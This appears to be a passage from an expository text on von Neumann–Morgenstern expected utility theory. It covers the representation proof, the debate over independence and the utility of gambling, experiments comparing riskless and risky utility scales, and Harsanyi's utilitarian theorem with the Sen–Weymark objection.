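4. Take any lottery L that gives the outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. By independence, replacing o₁ with the equally good lottery S(u(o₁)) leaves the whole exactly as good as before. Do the same for the other outcomes. By transitivity, L is as good as the compound lottery that results from all these replacements.

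5. The compound lottery can end only in T or W. By reduction, it is as good as a simple lottery that gives T with probability p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ). This sum is EU(L), so L ∼ S(EU(L)).

6. The same holds for any other lottery M. By transitivity, she ranks L and M as she ranks S(EU(L)) and S(EU(M)), and by step 2 she prefers whichever has the higher expected utility.

On this scale, the expected utility of a lottery is the probability of the best outcome in a two-prize lottery that the person finds equally good. The multiplying and adding come from the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, and no step involves pleasure or satisfaction.

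The uniqueness clause follows quickly. Suppose another function u′ also fits her preferences. Since oᵢ is as good as a lottery with a chance u(oᵢ) of T and otherwise W, u′ must give both the same expected value:

u′(oᵢ) = u(oᵢ)·u′(T) + [1 − u(oᵢ)]·u′(W) = [u′(T) − u′(W)]·u(oᵢ) + u′(W).

This has the form au(oᵢ) + b, and a is positive because T is better than W. Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility is therefore measured on an interval scale.

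Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that u exists and is unique. Lean establishes that a conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, and Li's continuity axiom is stronger than the usual one. Whenever L ≽ M ≽ N and L ≻ N, it requires some mixture of L and N to be strictly better than M. If M is L itself, some mixture of L with the inferior N must be better than L, which independence forbids. Taken literally, Li's axioms can all hold only for a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. Applying the continuity axiom only when L ≻ M ≻ N removes the problem.

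### Measuring three holidays and an umbrella

A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She finds Bangkok as good as a gamble with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 0.75.

Suppose she must now choose between an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam and a 0.4 chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam. The first has an expected utility of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0 = 0.375 and the second has 0.4, so she should prefer the second. In the proof, the reason for this preference does not involve utility. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ¾ chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam, so she values the first lottery the same as a 0.375 chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam, and the second lottery gives her a slightly higher chance of Cardiff.

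She can also measure outcomes that are better or worse than both of the two she started with. Suppose she likes Dublin more than Cardiff, and finds Cardiff exactly as good as an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam. Then 1 = ½·u(Dublin), so Dublin has utility 2. If she likes Edinburgh less than Amsterdam, and finds Amsterdam exactly as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Edinburgh, then 0 = ½ + ½·u(Edinburgh), so Edinburgh has utility −1.

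Given these answers, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 and Dublin has 2, so she should find Bangkok exactly as good as a 0.375 chance of Dublin and otherwise Amsterdam. If she says it would take an even chance of Dublin to match Bangkok, no utilities fit all her answers, and she has violated one of the axioms or reduction. The method can also fail to assign a utility at all. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who ranks an outcome between two others but still prefers it to every lottery between them. That person has no indifference probability for the outcome, so step 3 of the proof cannot give it a number.

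We can use the same method to find which utilities describe the walker with the umbrella. If her utilities are 0, 5 and 10, she is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it when the chance of dry weather is one half. If they are 2, 4 and 8, she is indifferent when the chance is one third. Asking her at what chance she is indifferent therefore shows which set, if either, fits her preferences.

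### The missing independence axiom

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* never states the independence axiom, although most later discussion of the theory is about it. The first edition gave the axioms without the proof, which was planned for a journal but appeared instead as an appendix to the second edition in 1947. The axioms include a complete and transitive order, two continuity conditions, a version of reduction, and a condition now known as betweenness. Under betweenness, if M is better than L, then any mixture that gives each a positive probability is better than L and worse than M.

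Betweenness is weaker than independence, and its place in the list caused confusion. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that conditions of this kind were enough for expected utility. Samuelson persuaded Savage in 1950 that the theory needed full independence. Some later theories of choice keep betweenness but allow violations of independence.

Fishburn and Wakker explain how the original proof could be valid without the missing axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote their axioms for abstract "utilities" that people can mix with probabilities. These are best understood as classes of equally good lotteries. All the lotteries that the traveller finds as good as Bangkok form one such class. Mixing two classes makes sense only if it doesn't matter which lottery one takes from each. So if L and L′ are equally good, then pL + (1 − p)N and pL′ + (1 − p)N must be equally good too.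 This is independence for the case of indifference, and with a suitable order and continuity it implies the rest of the independence axiom.

A similar assumption lies behind adding masses. The mass of two objects together equals the sum of their masses only because replacing one object with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. This is a well-established physical fact about masses, but many experiments have found that people's preferences violate the corresponding assumption, so it needs a defence of its own.

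Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, identified the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first statements of independence for lotteries in 1950, in separate papers in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the remaining confusion in 1952 by showing how the original theory already contained the axiom. In the preface to their third edition, published in 1953, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that their choice of "natural operations" had covered its substance.

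### What von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were surprised by their result and asked, "Have we not shown too much?" Economists had often questioned whether people should value gambles by mathematical expectation, yet the two had derived expectation from axioms that seemed harmless. They wondered whether the axioms had introduced it indirectly.

They answered that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They read Bernoulli the same way, writing in a footnote that his solution to the St Petersburg game amounts to defining utility as the logarithm of a person's money. But Bernoulli had argued for the logarithm, so he meant it as more than a definition.

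This kind of definition still needs a proof, because nothing may fit it. If the traveller's preferences are circular, for example, there are no numbers whose averages follow them. The theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers exist. It implies little about what the numbers are, but it requires a person's preferences to be very orderly for her to have any.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also denied assuming that one preference can be stronger than another, and wrote that anyone who read them this way had completely misunderstood their procedure. They had assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities. Bangkok's 0.75 is therefore based only on which lottery the traveller would exchange it for. It would take a further argument to show that going from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as great an improvement as going from Bangkok to Cardiff. Fishburn's *Retrospective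 on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* (1989) reviews what they wrote about utility, partly because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing 45 years after their book.

### The utility of gambling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also raised the difficulty that an average of the utilities of the prizes seems to leave out whether a person enjoys or hates taking a chance. They replied that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated without contradiction "on this level". They admitted that this might seem paradoxical, but thought that anyone who had seriously tried to axiomatise the idea would probably agree.

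Suppose the traveller values a sure outcome at its utility, but values any real gamble at its expected utility plus a bonus of 0.1, because she likes the suspense. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, a 95 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam is worth 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 to her, while Cardiff for certain is worth 1. She would give up a sure trip to Cardiff for a lottery whose only other prize is a city she likes less. This violates independence. Because she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, she should also prefer it as the outcome in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. A smaller bonus leads to the same result with a higher chance of Cardiff. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the expected utility of a lottery already ranks it correctly among all her options, so no bonus is needed.

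"On this level" probably refers to the theory's description of a lottery only by its final outcomes and their probabilities. This description cannot distinguish a single draw from a series of draws that prolongs the suspense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that treating the two as equivalent came closest to excluding a utility of gambling, but they found it plausible unless economists had a much more refined psychology than the one then available.

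The first systematic attempt to measure a utility of gambling instead measured the sure amount a person valued as much as a gamble, minus the gamble's average payoff. In *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959) offered eight sailors and eight Stanford students choices between an even gamble for small sums of money and a sure amount, which they varied until the person was indifferent. Only two people, both students, had positive differences for every gamble in the range tested, and nobody had only negative ones. Adding the difference to the average payoff predicted the sailors' choices better than the average payoff alone, but it did not help with the students'. An ordinary curved utility function for money predicted the sailors' choices better still.

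As Marschak pointed out to them, anyone who maximises expected utility also fits their model. If a person's utility is the square root of the money she receives, an even chance of nothing or 100 ducats has an expected utility of 5, so it is worth 25 ducats to her, half its average payoff. On their measure, her utility of gambling is −25 ducats. But she needn't have any feelings about gambling. The second 50 ducats add less utility than the first, and vNM utilities already allow for that. An editorial-style note to the paper distinguishes this love or dislike of risk from a "love of danger", such as playing Russian roulette for its own sake. Someone who prefers a higher probability of a bad outcome does violate the theory.

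Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, modelled the idea directly, building on earlier work by Fishburn and by Schmidt. In their model, a person ranks real gambles by the expected value of a function u, but values sure outcomes by a different function, w. The difference between u and w represents her liking or dislike of gambling. They proved that if she also respects stochastic dominance, meaning that replacing a possible prize with a better one always improves a lottery, then u and w are the same and she maximises expected utility.

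The core of the proof is short. Take a sure outcome x and a better outcome y. By dominance, a lottery that gives y with a tiny probability p and otherwise x is better than x for sure, so

p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x) > w(x).

As p shrinks towards zero, the left-hand side approaches u(x), so u(x) cannot be less than w(x). The same argument with an outcome worse than x shows that u(x) cannot be greater. The two functions therefore agree, except perhaps for the best and worst outcomes, where adjusting w to match u would not change her preferences.

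People do sometimes violate dominance in this way. Diecidue and colleagues mention roulette players who bet the same stake on both odd and even. These players break even unless the ball lands on zero, when they lose both stakes, so they can lose money but never win any. A player who values money at face value, but adds one unit for the fun of any gamble, will make this pair of bets whenever each stake is below 18.5 units.

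One can keep dominance by giving up transitivity instead. A person might follow the gambling model except when she notices that one option is plainly better, in which case she chooses it. She could prefer a sure outcome x to a gamble Q, and Q to another gamble P, yet choose P over x because all of P's prizes are better than x. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a conflict with a principle as basic as dominance when they wrote of a contradiction, though this is speculation.

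The model can also describe sensible behaviour. If a sure prize is available at once but a gamble requires a contract and a wait, a person may reasonably accept a little less to avoid them. The contract and the wait are then part of what she gets if she gambles, and a description of the outcomes that covered everything she cares about would include them.

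## How the two kinds of utility come apart

Someone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms may also have a classical scale of utility, such as the one Alt built from judgements about improvements. Write v for the classical utility of an outcome and u for its vNM utility. If she prefers more v to less whenever nothing is at risk, then u and v put the outcomes in the same order, because both follow her preferences between sure things. There is therefore an increasing function f such that

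u = f(v).

For lotteries with finitely many prizes, the axioms place no further limit on f. We can apply any increasing function to v and rank lotteries by the average of the results, and the ranking will satisfy all four axioms, because ranking by the average of any set of numbers does. If f is a straight line, u is the v scale with a different zero and unit. If f curves, the two scales have different ratios of differences, so ranking lotteries by average u can lead to different choices than ranking them by average v.

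### Two people who agree about the outcomes

Ruth and Simon both value outcome A at 0, B at 50 and C at 100 on the v scale, and these numbers stand for the same amounts of good for each of them. Both therefore think that going from A to B is as great an improvement as going from B to C. Ruth is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability ½ and A otherwise. Simon is indifferent only when the probability of C is ¾. If we assign vNM utilities of 0 to A and 1 to C, then B has a vNM utility of 0.5 for Ruth and 0.75 for Simon.

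Now somebody offers each of them a choice between B and a 0.6 chance of C, otherwise A.

| Scale | A | B | C | Average for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, for both | 0 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Ruth's u | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Simon's u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.6 |

Ruth takes the gamble. Simon declines it, although its expected v is 60 and B's is only 50. He obeys the axioms as fully as she does, since he ranks every lottery over the three outcomes by the probability-weighted average of their values of u, which are 0, 0.75 and 1. To follow the advice to maximise expected utility, he must take B if "utility" means u and gamble if it means v.

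A critic can point out that Simon gives up ten units of expected v. Simon can answer that the gamble would give him 0 or 100, never 60, and that he would rather be sure of 50. The theorem does not settle this argument, because it applies equally to both of them. It would also apply to someone who is indifferent between B and a 0.25 chance of C, and who would therefore give up B for a 0.3 chance of C, which has an expected v of only 30.

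### Two reasons to be cautious about money

Bernoulli explained caution about money by the diminishing value of each extra ducat. A curved f can produce the same caution. Suppose a woman's vNM utility for m ducats is √m, so she is indifferent between 25 ducats and an even chance of nothing or 100. Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026) describes four ways to explain a utility curve that flattens like this one. The table applies them to her choice, with v scaled from 0 for nothing to 100 for 100 ducats. In every row, f has whatever shape makes u equal to √m, up to the choice of zero and unit.

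| How v grows with money | v of 25 ducats | Expected v of the gamble | Expected v she would give up for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to m | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| In proportion to √m | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| In proportion to m^¾ | about 35 | 50 | about 15 |
| In proportion to m² | about 6 | 50 | about 44 |

Only the second row matches Bernoulli's explanation. In the first row, each extra ducat is worth as much to her as the one before, and her caution comes entirely from her dislike of risking v. In the bottom row, each extra ducat is worth more than the one before, but she dislikes risking v so much that she still behaves like someone with diminishing marginal utility.

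Economists usually measure caution about money by −u″/u′, which is larger the more sharply u bends. Since u is f(v(m)), the chain rule splits this into two parts:

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−f″/f′).

The first part measures how quickly the value of an extra ducat falls, and the second measures caution about v, converted into ducats. For √m, the two parts add up to 1/(2m). If v grows as m^¾, each part is 1/(4m). If v grows as m², the first part is −1/m and the second is 3/(2m).

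The economist Menahem Yaari complained in 1987 that expected utility theory leaves attitudes to risk and to wealth "forever bonded together". Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, reply that the theory allows them to vary separately, since the value of money is only part of what shapes u. For example, each extra euro counts the same for a firm that exists only to make a profit, so if the firm turns down a gamble with a higher expected profit, the reason must lie in f. The distinction may also explain why people who are cautious in one part of life are not always cautious in another. Even if f stays the same, v may flatten quickly for money and slowly for something else.

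The two are harder to tell apart by watching what someone does. Alaoui and Penta imagine two scientists who see a man turn down risky bets. One thinks extra money is worth less and less to him, the other thinks he dislikes risk, and his choices between money gambles fit both views. The scientists could make progress if he would trade money for a second good at a known rate when nothing was at risk, because those trades would reveal v. If the amount he had of this good also never changed how he ranked gambles for money, f would have to be either a straight line or an exponential curve.

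Dietrich reaches the same two shapes from a condition on v alone: if every possible result of a lottery improves by the same amount of v, the sure outcome that is exactly as good as the lottery must improve by that amount too. Someone who finds an even chance of 1 or 2 as good as a sure 1.4 must find an even chance of 2 or 3 as good as a sure 2.4. Simon meets this condition if

f(v) = (9/8) × (1 − 3^(−v/50)),

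which gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for his three outcomes. He would then also be indifferent between a sure 150 and a ¾ chance of 200, otherwise 100.

This condition goes beyond the four axioms, which would allow Simon to grow bolder as his life improves. Dietrich shows that even with this condition, a person's preferences between lotteries do not fully determine v, because they leave open her general attitude to risk and the zero and unit of the scale. Simon's choices could be those of a cautious man who values B at 50, or of a man who values B at 75 and ranks lotteries by their average v.

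*What is risk aversion* questions whether an attitude to risk is a special kind of attitude. It extends the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to cover statements about chances, and treats caution as a matter of how much a person wants various chances of getting a good. On that view, Simon's refusal shows how little he wants a 0.6 chance of C, and need not be explained by a separate taste for safety.

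### Ellsberg and Baumol on "cardinal" utility

Economists call a utility scale cardinal if it represents more than the order of preferences. Many at first thought von Neumann and Morgenstern were reviving the measurable utility that Pareto had given up. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Samuelson in 1950 and William Baumol in 1951 condemned the theory for this reason.

Daniel Ellsberg tried to clear up the confusion in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). He explained that Jevons and Alfred Marshall had used their utility index to analyse choices between sure things, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's index was for choices between risky ones. An economist who knew only that Ruth and Simon both value B at 50 could not predict which of them would gamble, and one who knew only their vNM utilities would not know that they agree about the improvements. Ellsberg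 also had doubts about the new theory. He thought that a rule based on the mean and variance of the money at stake might predict choices just as well, and he doubted that people have to be as consistent as the axioms demand.

Baumol returned to the subject in *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958). He promised in its opening paragraph, which Econlib quotes, to show that in the older economists' sense the index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure". According to HET Website, the theory starts from preferences between lotteries, so any numbers that keep the lotteries in the right order represent those preferences. Simon's expected utilities are 0.75 for B and 0.6 for the gamble. Squaring them gives 0.5625 and 0.36, which leaves B ahead. But if we square the utilities of the three outcomes before averaging, B gets 0.5625 and the gamble gets 0.6, which wrongly ranks the gamble first.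 The numbers for outcomes are fixed, apart from their zero and unit, only because we chose to represent his preferences by averaging.

These numbers measure a rate of exchange. To Simon, having B instead of A is worth a ¾ chance of having C instead of A. This rate resembles the marginal rate of substitution, which Hicks and Allen used to replace marginal utility, except that one of the two goods is a probability. An ordinalist can accept such a rate without believing that anyone has amounts of satisfaction.

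Many economists went further and rejected v altogether. The economist Quiggin recounts that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept" in 1951, while the French economist Maurice Allais argued that a proper theory needed both a cardinal utility of wealth and a separate account of attitudes to risk. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) connect economists' lasting reluctance to accept cardinal utility with the view that choices are the main kind of data. If Arrow was right, f does not exist, and we can say only that Ruth and Simon rank lotteries differently. In that case nobody can criticise Simon for giving up expected v or use u to measure v.

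### Luce and Raiffa's four fallacies

In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa said it was a common mistake to think that a person prefers an option because it has a higher vNM utility. Simon's utility for B is 0.75 because of what he prefers, so citing the number to explain why he turns down the gamble would be circular. He might turn it down because he dreads A, or because he has promised his family not to take risks. If he obeys the axioms, though, utilities worked out from some of his choices can still be used to predict others.

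It is also a mistake to subtract something for risk after calculating expected utility, because vNM utilities already include any caution a person has. Suppose that a woman's vNM utilities for four outcomes are 0, 4, 6 and 10. An even chance of 4 or 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10 both have an expected utility of 5, so she is indifferent between them, even if she is cautious and the first varies less. If the four numbers were amounts of v, she could well prefer the first gamble, as Simon would if his f has the exponential shape given above.

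The other two mistakes are comparing differences in utility and comparing utilities between people. Simon's utility rises by 0.75 from A to B and by 0.25 from B to C, yet he judges the two improvements to be equal. B has a utility of 0.75 for Simon and 0.5 for Ruth, but it is equally good for both of them.

### Lotteries with infinitely many prizes

The axioms do restrict f if they apply to lotteries with infinitely many prizes, like the St Petersburg game. Then u must be bounded, which means it must stay between two fixed numbers. The proof needs one extra assumption, that if every prize in a lottery is at least as good as an outcome W, the lottery is too.

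Suppose that u had no upper limit. Let W have utility 0 and let B be an outcome with utility 1.

1. Since u has no upper limit, there are prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8, and so on. Let L be the lottery that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ.

2. Let L_N be the same lottery with every prize after the Nth replaced by W. Each of the first N prizes adds at least 1 to its expected utility, so EU(L_N) is at least N. By independence and the extra assumption, L is at least as good as L_N, however large N is. It is therefore better than B.

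3. By continuity, some mixture pL + (1 − p)W is exactly as good as B. The probability p must be positive, because W is worse than B.

4. By independence, this mixture is at least as good as pL_N + (1 − p)W, which has an expected utility of at least pN. Once N is greater than 1/p, that is more than 1, so the mixture is better than B. This contradicts step 3.

The same argument with worse and worse prizes shows that u cannot fall without limit. Fishburn later showed that Savage's theory has a similar consequence.

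Nothing in the argument limits v. If every extra day of a happy life adds the same amount of good, then a long enough life can contain any amount. Someone who accepts this and obeys the axioms for all these lotteries must have an f that levels off. For example, f(v) might be 1 − e^(−v/100) for outcomes with a v of zero or more. A person with this f and a sure v of 1,000 would refuse a 1 in 20,000 risk of falling to zero, however much v she would gain otherwise. That looks extreme, but anyone who ranks lotteries by their average v, with v unlimited, must either leave some infinite lotteries unranked or break another of the conditions.

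Bernoulli's logarithm rises without limit, so it cannot be the vNM utility of anyone who obeys the axioms for every such lottery. Simon's exponential f levels off as v rises but falls without limit as v falls, so he too would break a condition if outcomes could be bad enough.

### Measuring both scales in the same people

If we trust what people say about improvements, we can find out whether f is straight for them. Decision theorists have compared the two scales since the 1970s, usually by asking people how strongly they preferred one outcome to another and then offering them gambles. But different ways of working out u from gambles gave different answers, and McCord and de Neufville found in 1983 that these answers differed from each other as much as from the riskless scale.

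Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, interviewed 50 economics students near Paris and kept the answers of 47. The sums were large, from 5,000 French francs upwards (about $850), so the choices were hypothetical. For the first scale, each student compared two gambles:

- a ⅓ chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000
- a ⅓ chance of some larger sum t₁, otherwise 1,000

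The researchers adjusted t₁ until the student was indifferent. They then put t₁ in place of the 5,000 and looked for a still larger sum t₂, and so on up to t₆. At every step the larger prize has to make up for the same loss, 1,000 francs instead of 2,000 with probability ⅔. The steps are therefore equal in utility:

u(t₁) − u(5,000) = u(t₂) − u(t₁) = … = 2 × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

For the riskless scale there were no gambles. Each student named a sum s₂ such that going from t₁ to s₂ would be as great an improvement as going from 5,000 to t₁, and continued in the same way up to s₆. The average answers, in francs, were these:

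| Steps above 5,000 | From gambles | From judged improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (the same sum) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

On both scales the steps grow longer, so an extra franc adds less at higher sums. None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant (p-values from 0.12 to 0.21), but this does not show that the scales are the same. The judged sums are higher in every row after the shared one, by 12 per cent in the last, and the answers varied so much between students that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Abdellaoui and colleagues also note that the gambles lead people to think about strength of preference, which may have brought the answers closer together.

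To check the first scale, they asked 34 of the students what sure sum would be as good as a gamble between 5,000 francs and t₆. When the chance of t₆ was ⅓, the average answer was 10,011 francs, which roughly fits the other measurements. When the chance was ⅔, the average was 13,329 francs. On a scale from 0 to 1, that sum should have a utility of ⅔, the same as t₄, but t₄ averaged about 18,000 francs. The difference was far too large to be due to chance. On average, then, no single set of vNM utilities fitted the students' choices.

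The researchers explained the discrepancy with prospect theory, in which people give probabilities too much or too little weight. Earlier experiments had suggested that people treat a ⅔ chance as if it were about 0.51, but a ⅓ chance as roughly ⅓. With these weights, all four sets of measurements agreed. Stalmeier and Bezembinder had found similar agreement in 1999 for judgements about how much of the time people would suffer from migraine.

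These results give some support to the idea that people use one scale of value for both sure things and gambles. But v agrees with the utility of prospect theory, which is not vNM utility because people do not average it with the true probabilities. If we had assumed expected utility and used only the gambles with a ⅔ chance, we would have concluded that f was sharply curved. Using only those with a ⅓ chance, we would have found it nearly straight. Part of what looks like caution about v may therefore be a way of treating probabilities. The experiment cannot show this for any particular student, because the researchers took the weights from other studies and got no significant results for individuals.

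Later work makes a single scale of value look less likely. In *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (2013), Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt, l'Haridon and Paraschiv compared utility measured from gambles with utility measured from choices between sums of money at different dates, which involve no stated risk. In two experiments, utility was more curved for gambles than for choices over time, and a person's curve for one did not predict their curve for the other.

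## Whether von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers measure how good outcomes are

Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that f is a straight line, so that vNM utility measures how good outcomes are once we choose a suitable zero and unit. The name comes from Daniel Bernoulli, who averaged the value of wealth without explaining why anyone should. In symbols, there are numbers a and b, with a positive, such that

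u(x) = a·v(x) + b for every outcome x.

Here v(x) is how good x is for a person, and u represents the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her. This ranking may differ from her preferences. If it satisfies the axioms, the hypothesis amounts to the claim that one lottery is better for her than another exactly when its expected good is higher.

If the hypothesis is true, and u is only v in other units, the theorem supports the classical rule of ranking lotteries by average v. It does so even for a gamble that somebody faces only once, where the long-run argument for the rule fails. Simon values B at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, yet finds it as good as a gamble with a ¾ chance of C and a ¼ chance of A. Under the hypothesis, either B is really worth 75 to him or he is wrong about which gambles are good for him.

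### Broome on the meaning of "how much better"

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) analysed good using methods that economists had developed for preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that the better of two options is the one a rational person would prefer. In the chapter "The Coherence of Good", he argues that betterness satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, both for each person and overall. If so, there is a vNM utility for good as well as for preference. Bernoulli's hypothesis could still be false, because what is better for a person might depend on the average of √v rather than of v.

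Broome's case for the hypothesis concerns what amounts of good are. Most people understand the claim that B is better than A, but it is less clear what Simon means when he adds that going from A to B is as great an improvement as going from B to C. Broome suggests that such claims may get their meaning from how we weigh goods against each other, for example when we consider a gamble. To compare B with an even chance of A or C, Simon has to weigh a possible gain, C instead of B, against an equally likely loss, A instead of B. If they balance, the two steps are equal in the only sense that matters for the decision. Since Simon prefers B, he gives the loss more weight, and on this view his "50" does not measure anything.

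If risk alone determines the size of the differences in goodness between outcomes, Broome has chosen a scale more than he has discovered one. As the debate over "cardinal" utility showed, representing the order of the lotteries by average utility is itself a choice. Broome's scale would look more like a discovery if people could also weigh goods without considering gambles and arrived at the same scale. One of the main arguments about Bernoulli's hypothesis began with weighing the good of different people.

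### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi offered a proof in 1955. His theorem assumes that everyone uses the same known probabilities, and it has three premises:

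- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The social ranking, of lotteries as better or worse overall, satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

The conclusion is that a weighted sum of the individuals' vNM utilities represents the social ranking:

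W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, with every weight positive.

The proof is short. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall. The expected social utility of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of the individuals' expected utilities. Call this dependence F. If we mix two lotteries in the proportions p and 1 − p, we mix everyone's expected utilities in those proportions, and the expected social utility as well. So for any two lists x and y,

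F(px + (1 − p)y) = pF(x) + (1 − p)F(y).

A function with this property has no curvature, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. We can choose positive weights because anything that is better for one person and worse for nobody is better overall.

Suppose a planner decides what Ruth and Simon each receive, and each of them cares only about their own outcome. For A, B and C, Ruth's vNM utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1, and Simon's are 0, 0.75 and 1. The planner thinks that Ruth having C and Simon having A is exactly as good as the reverse, so she must give their utilities equal weight, which we can set at 1. Each of those arrangements then has a social utility of 1. If both people have B, the social utility is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so she must think that arrangement better.

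We can reach the same result without adding anything. Suppose the planner tosses a coin to decide who gets C and who gets A. She regards the two results as equally good, so by independence the toss is as good as either of them. The toss is exactly as good for Ruth as having B, but worse for Simon. By the Pareto condition, giving both of them B is therefore better than the toss, and so better than giving one of them C and the other A. Simon's caution has led the planner to prefer the equal outcome, although she started with no view about inequality. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, notes that this link between risk and inequality was Harsanyi's original purpose.

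Harsanyi also argued from impartiality. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. If she obeys the axioms and accepts each person's own ranking of lotteries, she will rank arrangements by the sum of people's vNM utilities. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar device, but held that people behind his "veil of ignorance" would make the worst position as good as possible.

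Broome shows that when people form their own estimates of probability, the three premises of the 1955 theorem can all hold only if everybody agrees about the probability of every event. One response is to apply the Pareto condition to outcomes but not to uncertain prospects, since a government might defer to what people want without deferring to what they believe. The social ranking then need not follow a sum of people's utilities. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when a social ranking violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function stays close to a weighted sum.

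### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not justify weighting people equally. Each person's vNM scale has an arbitrary unit, so if we multiply all of Ruth's utilities by ten, the planner must divide Ruth's weight by ten to keep the same ranking. The planner set the weights in the example by judging that C for Ruth matters as much as C for Simon, which she could not have learned from their separate rankings of lotteries. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which could guarantee equal weights only if the scale of each person's utilities had a meaning of its own. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, accordingly describes Harsanyi's results as "weighted utilitarian" rules.

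We need some basis for comparing one person's well-being with another's. Nebel (2021) explains in *Utils and Shmutils* that, without one, a rule for ranking distributions of well-being must not change its ranking when we rescale one person's utilities and leave the others alone. The only such rules that also respect the Pareto condition are dictatorships, in which one person's good decides every comparison, a second person's good breaks the ties, and so on.

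Some theorists look for the missing comparisons in "extended preferences", such as preferring to be Ruth with B over being Simon with C. They argue that everyone must have the same extended preferences if we include everything that makes people's preferences differ in the options being compared. Broome objects that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Simon's upbringing may explain why he prefers safety without being one of the things he is choosing between. Even a complete set of comparable numbers might not be enough. Nebel (2023) argues that talk of a sum of well-being presupposes much more.

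### Sen and Weymark's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that even if the planner's weights are right, her sum is not a sum of welfare. The v scale assigns the three outcomes 0, 50 and 100, and these amounts are the same for Ruth and Simon.

| Ruth has | Simon has | Sum of vNM utilities | Sum of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1.25 | 100 |
| C | A | 1 | 100 |
| A | C | 1 | 100 |

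A utilitarian who adds v is indifferent between the three arrangements, but the planner prefers the first. Changing the weights on people's v would not make the two agree. If Simon's weight is s, the planner counts his step from A to B as 0.75s and his step from B to C as 0.25s, while a weighted sum of v must count them equally. The planner satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, yet she maximises the sum of f(v), with a different f for each person, and this is a weighted sum of v only if each f is a straight line. In Weymark's formal version of the objection, a person's vNM utilities rank sure outcomes correctly, but so does any increasing transformation of them, and Harsanyi gave no reason to treat u rather than one of the others as the measure of welfare.

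Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes Harsanyi's answer to Sen. Harsanyi complained that Sen would have us maximise a sum of vNM utilities while refusing to call them welfare, in a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves calls this a non-reply, and it does miss the point, because Sen doubted that the quantity being summed was welfare at all. Sen imagined a dialogue in which one speaker cannot relate the other's welfare numbers to any observed behaviour, and the other replies that the numbers come from introspection. Neither side could persuade the other, because they disagreed about whether numbers that can't be tested against people's choices mean anything.

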